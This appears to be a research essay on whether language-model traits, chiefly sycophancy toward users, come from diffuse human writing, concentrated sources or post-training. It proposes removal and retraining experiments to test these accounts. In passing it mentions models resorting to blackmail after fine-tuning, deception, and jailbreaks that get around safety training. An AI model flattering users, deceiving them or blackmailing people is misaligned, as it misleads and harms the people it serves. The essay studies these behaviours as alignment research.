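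Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, ran a far more controlled comparison for its *FineWeb* dataset (2024), but it measured abilities rather than traits. Researchers trained 192 models of 1.8 billion parameters, two on each Common Crawl snapshot. They also counted phrases that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "as a large language model". The frequency of these phrases was about the same in every snapshot until early 2023, then rose steeply. Models trained on the latest snapshots did well on standard benchmarks, so the added chatbot text doesn't seem to have harmed them much. The same design could show whether models trained on newer snapshots agree with users more, provided models this small can hold a conversation.

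### Chat data placed in midtraining

Developers also deliberately include assistant text in the training data for base models. Late in OLMo 3's base training, Ai2 ran a midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens, about 58 percent of which it labelled as synthetic.

| Midtraining data | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific documents | 32.5% |
| Code, about half of it synthetic | 20.0% |
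| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Worked reasoning from other models | 8.3% |
| Instructions with replies | 6.1% |

The last row includes 1.45 million documents from Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning data. Ai2 removed the special markers between turns and joined the messages with blank lines, but these are otherwise largely the same examples that developers use in post-training. Gemini, QwQ and OpenAI's models wrote much of the worked reasoning, and GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. Ai2's stated purpose was to prepare the model for post-training. *OLMo 2 32B* describes how Ai2 had already put instruction data into midtraining for an earlier model.

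Chatbot text also influenced which web pages OLMo 3 learned from before midtraining. Ai2 trained a classifier to score page quality, using four collections as examples of good text. Three consist largely of chatbot replies, and the fourth contains explanations by Reddit users. Ai2 then discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Such a filter could favor pages that read like an assistant's replies over other pages on the same subject, which could tilt a corpus toward that style even if people had written every page in it.

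This complicates several earlier results, because the "base model" in studies of recent models has often already been trained on many assistant replies. OLMo 3's sharp rise in yielding to users came just after midtraining began, and the midtrained model that Rosser and Lee started from already had most of the habits they tried to remove.

Developers don't all do this to the same extent. A summary of a conference talk by AI Engineer (2026) contrasts Nemotron 3 Ultra, which includes examples in the style of fine-tuning data earlier in training, with MAI-Thinking-1, which relies on human-produced data and uses less web text. Comparing the two base models might be informative, but they differ in many other ways.

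### Many pages, few writers

Chatbot text is now spread across millions of pages, but most of it comes from a small number of models, much like the Chinese state news that had spread from a concentrated source to unofficial sites. Those models have consistent habits. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes became about twice as frequent on the web between 2023 and 2026, and that constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. Dolezal and colleagues found evidence that AI text makes the web more positive in tone and less varied in meaning.

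Consistency matters because human tendencies partly cancel out. Suppose people wrote 900,000 pages of a corpus and chatbots wrote 100,000, and that each page pushes a model either toward or away from agreeing with users, always by the same amount.

| Writers | Pages | Share pushing toward agreement | Net push, in pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900,000 | 50.5% | 9,000 |
| Chatbots | 100,000 | 90% | 80,000 |

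Chatbot text makes up a tenth of this corpus but accounts for about nine tenths of the net push. At these rates, it would contribute as much as human text even if it made up only 1.2 percent of the pages.

Because every page has the same weight, the effective number of documents is a million, which is as diffuse as possible. Suppose that three chatbots wrote 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 of the pages, and that every human page has a different author. If each writer counts as one source, weighted by the number of pages they wrote, the effective number falls from a million to about 260. An attribution method that ranks individual pages can't show this difference.

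A detector would not easily remove the influence either. If it caught 72.5 percent of the chatbot pages, the rest would still supply a net push of 22,000 pages, more than twice the human contribution. Imperfect filtering of harmful examples has the same problem on a much smaller scale. Keeping only text from before November 2022 would work better, but it would exclude everything people have written since.

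An assistant trait in a recent base model is therefore weak evidence about human writing. The trait could have arisen in one company's post-training, spread across the web in replies from that company's chatbot, and entered another company's pretraining corpus. A researcher who studied only the second company's model would find the trait before post-training and might conclude that it came from people. The post-training account would still be right about the trait's origin, which was the post-training of an earlier model.

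Even when a model learns a habit from chatbot text, the habit may have originated in human writing. Bestvater and colleagues note that journalists and academics often use em dashes, and that chatbots use them more than people typically do. A later model can learn this exaggerated use from chatbot text. Results from models that predate ChatGPT are more useful than newer results for testing whether human text alone produces sycophancy, but Perez and colleagues' results conflict with nostalgebraist's.

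### A model of the world before 1931

Some researchers have trained models on text from much earlier than 2022. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They chose that cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. Similar projects include Ranke-4B, GPT-1900 and Mr. Chatterbox.

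They ask, among other things, how much of what researchers know about language models concerns human language and culture in general, and how much concerns the web. To help answer this, they trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, with the same architecture and amount of computation as talkie. Talkie did about as well as the twin on language understanding and numeracy but worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Given a few examples of Python code, talkie could also write some very simple programs, even though its training text predates digital computers.

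These tests measure ability, and there is less evidence about dispositions. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to talkie or GPT-5.5 and had them predict whether the model would judge morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Many people believe that society used to be more moral than it is now. After the task, the talkie group held this belief less strongly than the GPT-5.5 group. Talkie's judgments probably reflected old attitudes that the participants found worse than they had imagined, but the experiment measured the participants' beliefs rather than the model's traits.

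One anecdote illustrates another trait, the readiness to state plausible falsehoods. In *Introducing talkie*, a blog post about the release, Willison (2026) describes asking talkie for an SVG, a type of computer image file, of a pelican riding a bicycle. Talkie replied that one had been generated in 1860, and that the idea came from pelicans seen fishing on horseback by the Rhine. Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts that a base model will guess regardless of when its corpus was written, and talkie could not have learned to guess from web forums. But this is only one reply, and talkie had also been through post-training.

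That post-training makes the chat version of talkie poor evidence about its corpus. It had three stages:

1. Levine and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on questions and answers that they derived from old reference works, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter writing.
2. They had talkie reply to new prompts, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the replies, and trained talkie toward the better ones. Claude's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
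3. They fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback made the model's behavior less true to its period. After reinforcement learning, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters was "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists common on the web. Cookbooks and manuals also contain numbered lists, but the habit appeared after reinforcement learning, so the modern judge's preferences are the likelier source. A model can evidently pick up a trait from its judge even if the trait is rare in the corpus. Willison points out that Mr. Chatterbox also depended on modern models for its training conversations.

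Etiquette manuals commonly advise readers not to contradict people, which makes them a real version of the customer-service manual in the earlier example. If the chat version of talkie deferred to users, the cause could be pre-1931 writing in general, the etiquette manuals in particular, or Claude.

### What a clean comparison would need

Yakura and colleagues observe that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date, and this is true of talkie's twin. Its training corpus, FineWeb, includes snapshots from after 2022, so if the twin flattered users more than talkie did, the reason could be chatbot text, the habits of people online, or the century between the two corpora. Separating these explanations would take at least four models.

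| Comparison | Main difference |
|---|---|
| Text from before 1931 and web text from before November 2022 | Period and type of writing, without chatbots in either |
| Web text from before November 2022 and recent web text | Chatbot text on the web |
| Recent web text with and without chat data in midtraining | Chat data added by developers |

The old corpus also needs to be free of newer text. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronisms, but talkie still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. A few leaked history books probably matter little for sycophancy. Leaked text about computers or AI would matter more, since the model could learn from it what an AI assistant is supposed to be like.

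The old and modern training texts also have to match in quality. Software makes mistakes when it turns scans of old books into text. In Levine and colleagues' tests, models trained on such text learned 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. An old-text model might therefore show a trait weakly just because it is a worse model. Adding similar errors to the modern text would make the comparison fairer, as would matching the proportions of letters, novels and news.

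The simplest way to avoid using a modern judge is to test the base models directly, with prompts written as dialogue. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use their old-text models as judges. Giving every model the same modern post-training would instead test whether differences between corpora survive that training.

The tests would have to suit both periods. A modern rater could easily mistake the ordinary courtesy of a letter from 1900 for flattery. A safer test would measure how often a model changes its answer after an objection and subtract how often it does so after a neutral remark, as *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* did. Each corpus would also need several training runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

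The compute needed for part of this is manageable. Hugging Face's 192 small models took a little over 60,000 processor-hours in total, about as much as three of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs.

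## What observations could refute the account

Critics often complain that the diffuse account fits any result. If traits come from "all of human writing", the account can explain both a model that flatters its users and one that contradicts them, because human writing includes both flattery and argument.

Removal experiments can't refute the account if its defenders are allowed to explain away either result. If deleting the documents that seem responsible for a trait changes little, they can say that the trait must be diffuse. If the deletion works, as it partly did for refusal, they can call that trait an exception.

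A failed removal is weak evidence anyway, because a poor attribution method, a redundant source or a source in an earlier stage of training could also explain it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed seven possible reasons why filtering fine-tuning data fails:

1. Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter.
2. The remaining data carry the trait subliminally.
3. The model learned a persona with the trait in pretraining, and some fine-tuning data (such as replies that state the assistant's name) tell it that it is this persona.
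4. The model infers from the remaining data that the assistant is the kind of character that has the trait.
5. The fine-tuning data leave open how to behave in the test, so the model falls back on its pretraining.
6. Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the replies are, as might happen if every prompt were a trick question.
7. Pretraining fixed the trait so firmly that no fine-tuning data would prevent it.

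If the trait came from mild examples, subliminal cues or an inferred persona, its source in the fine-tuning data would be diffuse. If it came from pretraining, its source there could be diffuse or concentrated. A batch of strange prompts that the filter missed would be a concentrated source.

### Explanations that cite everything

Geneticists have had the same worry. By 2009, they had linked 20 common genetic variants to height, which together explained less than 3 percent of the variation between people. Goldstein (2009), in *Common Genetic Variation and Human Traits*, warned that if a trait depended on a large part of the genome, "in pointing at everything, genetics would point at nothing".

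Goldstein extrapolated from the 20 known effects and estimated that about 93,000 common variants would be needed to explain 80 percent of the variation in height. Even if every undiscovered variant explained 0.05 percent of the variation, 1,500 would be needed. He thought it more likely that rarer variants with larger effects were responsible, which is the genetic counterpart of the concentrated account. A claim about how many causes a trait has can be refuted, and the effective number of documents would allow a similarly refutable claim about a language model.

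Some philosophers of science would say that listing every influence doesn't explain anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes Michael Strevens's theory, in which one starts with everything that influenced an event and drops or weakens whatever isn't needed to guarantee that it happened. If a rock breaks a window, the rock's exact angle affects how the glass shatters but not whether it does, so it isn't part of the explanation.

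If training on any of many different subsets of a corpus would make a model agree with its users, no particular document, such as a fan letter, is needed to explain the agreement. The explanation is then a fact about the corpus as a whole, perhaps that people who reply to each other agree more often than they object. That statistic might be a good explanation of sycophancy, although "all of human writing" would be a poor one.

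A defender of the diffuse account doesn't have to settle how much detail an explanation should omit before saying which property of the corpus matters. Researchers could then change that property and see whether the trait changes. Philosophers disagree about how much detail to omit. Carl Craver argues that a description of a mechanism is only a sketch if it omits relevant details, and his critics reply that omitting details can improve an explanation. Others hold that a good explanation cites causes that are "just enough" for their effects. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, doubts that this rule, as its advocates have formulated it, favors high-level causes.

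### A version that can fail

A testable version of the account has to name a trait, a corpus and a training recipe. It then claims that no small set of documents matters much more than a random set of the same size. In symbols, for every set S that makes up at most a share ε of the corpus,

|T(without S) − T(without R)| ≤ δ

Here T is the level of the trait after retraining, R is a random set the same size as S, and δ is the margin. For example, the trait could be how often OLMo 3 7B drops a correct answer after an objection that gives no reason, with ε set to 1 percent of the pretraining documents and δ to 5 percentage points.

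A single set of documents that exceeds the margin refutes this claim. Failed searches for such a set can't prove the claim, because nobody could test every set, but they are stronger evidence for it if the same method has found the responsible documents in a corpus where researchers planted them.

Defenders have to choose ε and δ before the experiment. When Tice and colleagues filtered out 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, misaligned choices fell by 14 points on one set of questions, about 10 points more than removing a typical 9.3 percent would explain. This result would count against the diffuse account of that trait if ε were 10 percent and δ were 5 points, but it would be irrelevant if ε were 1 percent, because the filter removed more data than that.

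The claim is still too strict, because it can fail even when every document has the same influence. In an earlier example, 900,000 pages by human authors had a net push of 9,000 pages toward agreeing with users. Deleting 9,000 of the pages that favor agreeing, only 1 percent of the total, eliminates the net push, while deleting 9,000 random pages reduces it by 1 percent. Deleting any other 9,000 pages that favor agreeing would have had the same effect, so the deleted pages had no special influence.

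Researchers can solve this problem with a second comparison, in which they delete random documents that push the model in the same direction. A classifier could identify these documents. In the example, this works just as well as deleting the chosen 9,000. But if the disposition comes from ten copies of a manual, deleting those ten has a much larger effect than deleting ten other agreeable documents. Proponents of the diffuse account should therefore have to predict that deleting a chosen set has little more effect than deleting random documents of the same tendency.

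### Six tests and their predictions

The table assumes that every model goes through the same post-training and that researchers measure the trait in the finished assistant.

| Test | Diffuse | Concentrated | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Train on two disjoint random halves of a corpus | Same level in both | Same level, unless the source is a handful of documents | Same level in both |
| 2. Remove growing shares, targeted and random | The two curves stay close | The targeted curve drops early | Both curves stay flat |
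| 3. Remove a whole genre | A loss in line with its share, or none | Most of the trait goes with the right genre | No change |
| 4. Add back a small set | No more effect than similar sets of that size | Most of the trait returns | No change |
| 5. Predict the trait from corpus statistics | Broad averages predict it | Only the amount of text in the small set predicts it | Only the post-training data predict it |
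| 6. Use corpora from other periods or languages | The level follows the habits of those writers | No trait where the source is missing | Same level everywhere |

### Splitting a corpus in half

Researchers have run the first test on image generators. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of face photos and had both networks in each pair generate an image from the same random noise. When each set had 100 photos or fewer, each network reproduced photos from its own set. With 100,000 photos in each set, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble any photo in either set. Because the sets did not overlap, neither one was necessary for this result.

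*Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) replicated this but found that the two networks diverge when they start from an image with only a little noise. The networks seem to agree more on the overall structure of a face than on its fine details. According to *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026), later studies found that the agreement depends partly on simple statistics that both sets of photos share. This is close to the diffuse account of text, although a generated face is a single output and not a trait.

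Training two language models on random halves of a corpus would be a less informative test than it sounds. Each half would contain about half of every large genre, so both models could learn a trait from the same genre. Even ten copies of a manual would all land in the same half only once in 512 random splits. If the models differed greatly on a trait, it probably came from a few documents, but if they agreed, it could still have come from a single genre, such as science fiction.

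The researchers would also need pairs of models trained on the same half, because even runs on identical data differ. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well a classifier could distinguish models that differed only in their starting weights or the order of their data. The differences faded as training went from 10 billion to 1 trillion tokens. If the researchers compared models early in training, they could therefore mistake such differences for effects of the data.

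### Removing documents and putting them back

In the second test, the gap between the two curves matters more than the slope of either one. Deleting a random half of the corpus also deletes half of any genre in it, so the trait could decline under the concentrated account too. The image classifiers of Ilyas and colleagues show how wide the gap can be. They did well when trained on a random half of their data, but removing 200 well-chosen images changed many of their answers. A third curve, for random documents that push in the same direction, would make the test fairer. Repeating some of the remaining documents would keep training the same length.

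If both curves stay flat, the cause could be redundancy or post-training. Testing the base models can distinguish the two, because if the cause is redundancy, the base models should have the trait at every point on the curve. Another way to distinguish them is to give different base models the same fine-tuning data, and one base model different fine-tuning data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this to study cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgment). The biases depended more on the base model than on the fine-tuning data. They also varied moderately between runs that differed only in their random seed, so the researchers averaged over three seeds.

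Removing a whole genre doesn't require a method for ranking individual documents. But if removing text about AI changes little, defenders of the concentrated account can attribute the trait to science fiction instead, and then to advice columns, so they should have to name the genre in advance. Alternatively, researchers could divide the corpus into, say, twenty genres and remove each in turn. They would also need to remove random sets of the same size for comparison. If every removal changed the trait roughly in proportion to the genre's share of the corpus, it would be hard to argue that the trait's source is concentrated in particular genres.

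Adding documents back tests whether a small set is sufficient, but the result is easy to misread. In Google DeepMind's experiments, Gemini 3 Flash didn't resort to blackmail after training on other models' replies to 10,000 prompts. Blackmail became more common when the team used Gemini's replies for just 89 of these prompts. Almost every other small batch of Gemini replies they tried also increased it, so the first result doesn't show that the source is concentrated. Confusion about the date rose more than expected only when the batch consisted of prompts that involve dates. By this test, blackmail has a more diffuse source than date confusion.

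### Predicting a trait before training

Defenders of the diffuse account can't reinterpret a result as easily if they have to predict it. They might propose that a model's sycophancy depends on how often replies in its corpus agree with the previous speaker. A test would then go as follows:

1. Measure this statistic in several corpora that differ in it.
2. Publish the predicted level of sycophancy for each corpus.
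3. Train several models on each corpus and give them all the same post-training.
4. Compare their sycophancy with the predictions, and with predictions based only on the amount of text about AI.

Ceron and colleagues compared political stances after the fact, and their corpora were too similar to give different predictions. A proper test needs corpora that express different stances.

The most direct attempt at forecasting, *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), collected over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset would make a failure such as deception or sycophancy more common. Forecasters were scored by how often they gave a higher probability to a case in which the failure increased than to one in which it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Leading language models scored only 0.48 to 0.65 when asked directly.

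The researchers' own system scored 0.801. One language model reads 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and reports any patterns that could corrupt a model. Another then rates how strongly the data push toward the failure in question and toward misbehavior in general. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments and how often the model already shows it. The forecasts were for models stronger than those used to fit the formula, and for different datasets.

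This is encouraging for prediction, but the researchers had built many of the datasets to contain a failure, which makes the problem easier than forecasting from a web corpus. The score also doesn't favor either account, because a reader of the data could notice either a small, harmful batch or a faint tendency in every example.

The nearest results on pretraining concern simpler behavior. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares a model's score on a test with how closely the word frequencies of its training corpus fit the words in that test. On a set of easy science questions, the word frequencies of FineWeb-Edu fit better than those of DCLM, another web corpus. Models with 3.36 billion parameters scored 73.7 percent after training on FineWeb-Edu and 70.2 percent after training on DCLM. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data,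 and Scale* (2025) reports that simple measures, such as how common a word or short phrase is, explain up to 98 percent of the variation in the probabilities models give to words. Neither result concerns a trait such as sycophancy, and a sycophantic reply can use words as common as those in a frank one.

### Other periods and languages

Defenders of the account can also explain away either result from a model trained on text from before 1931. If the model agrees too readily with users, they can say that people have always been polite, and if it doesn't, they can say that the web changed how people write. To prevent this, researchers have to measure how the writers of the old text treated each other and predict the model's behavior from that before testing it.

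The concentrated account is easier to refute here, at least the version that traces assistants' traits to text about AI. Writing from before 1931 contains almost no descriptions of AI assistants. If a base model trained on it were as sycophantic as a modern one, such descriptions couldn't be necessary for sycophancy. If the post-training account is right, the corpus should make no difference once both models have had the same post-training.

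Corpora in different languages have the advantage of coming from the same period, but the test prompts need translating, and an objection that is mild in one language may sound rude in another.

### How many runs a 5-point change requires

Suppose researchers want to know whether removing a chosen set of documents changes a trait by 5 percentage points more than removing a random set. They might compare one model from each condition by asking each 1,000 questions. But two models trained on the same data can also differ by 5 points.

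*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of variation. The researchers started from models with 1 billion parameters trained on 25 corpora, with three pretraining runs for each corpus, and put every model through the same safety training twice. They measured how often each model failed to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. As an estimate of the average for its corpus, a single model's rate had a standard error of 3.44 points. With three pretraining runs, it fell to 1.99 points.

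If the trait in question varies as much, the number of pretraining runs needed for each condition is approximately

n = 2 × (2.8/5)² × (3.44² + 50²/m)

where m is the number of prompts. The term 50²/m is the variance from giving each prompt one answer when about half of the answers show the trait. The 2.8 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 5-point change and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. With 1,000 prompts, the expression in the last bracket is 11.8 + 2.5 = 14.3, and n is 9.

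| Prompts per model | Standard error from the prompts | Pretraining runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 24 |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 8 |

Adding prompts beyond about 1,000 hardly helps, because training itself varies randomly. With the variation that Chang, Kuo and colleagues found, the difference between two single models has a standard error of 4.9 points even with unlimited prompts, so a 5-point change would be indistinguishable from chance. Without that variation, one model per condition and about 1,570 prompts would be enough to detect such a change.

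Repeating the post-training improves precision and takes less compute than adding pretraining runs. In the same study, the corpus accounted for 49 percent of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the post-training seed for 19 percent, though all three figures are very uncertain. If they are right, post-training each base model four times and asking every copy 1,000 questions would reduce the number of pretraining runs needed from nine to six.

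Tice and colleagues trained only one model per corpus, so their error bars show variation across eight question formats, not across training runs. If their models varied as much between runs as the smaller models did, the 14-point drop after filtering would be nearly three standard errors. The 6-point rise after adding text about misaligned AI would be little more than one standard error, so it could easily be chance. They cite research suggesting that training is fairly stable across seeds, in which case both results would be more reliable.

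The calculation also matters for results that seem to support the diffuse account. Finding no significant difference between targeted and random removal is weak evidence for the account if the experiment would have missed a 5-point change. With nine runs per condition and 1,000 prompts, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points either way, so an observed difference of 1 point would make a 5-point effect unlikely.

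### Cost and smaller models

Tice and colleagues needed 20,000 H100 hours for each 6.9-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a single comparison with nine runs for each of two conditions would take 18 runs and 360,000 hours. A pair of removal curves with five points each would take 90 runs and 1.8 million hours. This is expensive for a university, but repeated runs at this scale exist. Chang, Kuo and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, identical except for their starting weights, using about 15,000 A100 hours for each.

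Small models need far less compute. Hugging Face's 1.8-billion-parameter models took about 310 hours each. At that rate, the 18 runs would take 5,600 hours and the two curves would take 28,000.

Whether small models can stand in for large ones probably depends on the trait. The earlier evidence that small models can be used to find which data mixtures help large ones was about test-set loss, not traits. Chang, Kuo and colleagues found that models pretrained separately on the same data fail on noticeably different jailbreaks, and this held at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. Small models can therefore help to measure run-to-run variation, at least within that range.

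Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested whether one model's behavior predicts another's. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on sycophantic or unsafe answers about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behavior appeared in answers about other subjects. After a transformation that stretches out rates near 0 and 100 percent, the rates in one subject plotted against those in another fell close to a straight line, and different models mostly shared that line.

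A line fitted to four of the models typically explained 94 percent of the variation in the fifth for sycophancy, but only 67 percent for unsafe advice. In OLMo 3, one of the exceptions, training on unsafe advice about extreme sports affected medical advice much less than the other models' results would suggest. These were fine-tuning experiments, and the forecast used each model's measured behavior in one subject, not its corpus. Still, the results suggest that one model is a more reliable proxy for another on sycophancy than on unsafe advice.

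A small model may also lack a trait because it is a weak model, or make a source look too concentrated, as the two examples from Grosse and colleagues suggest. One compromise is to use small models to search for sets of documents that exceed the margin, then reserve the expensive training runs for removing the best candidate from a large model's corpus. If the effect disappears in the large model, the diffuse account would have failed for the small model's recipe, but this test would not have refuted it for the large model's.
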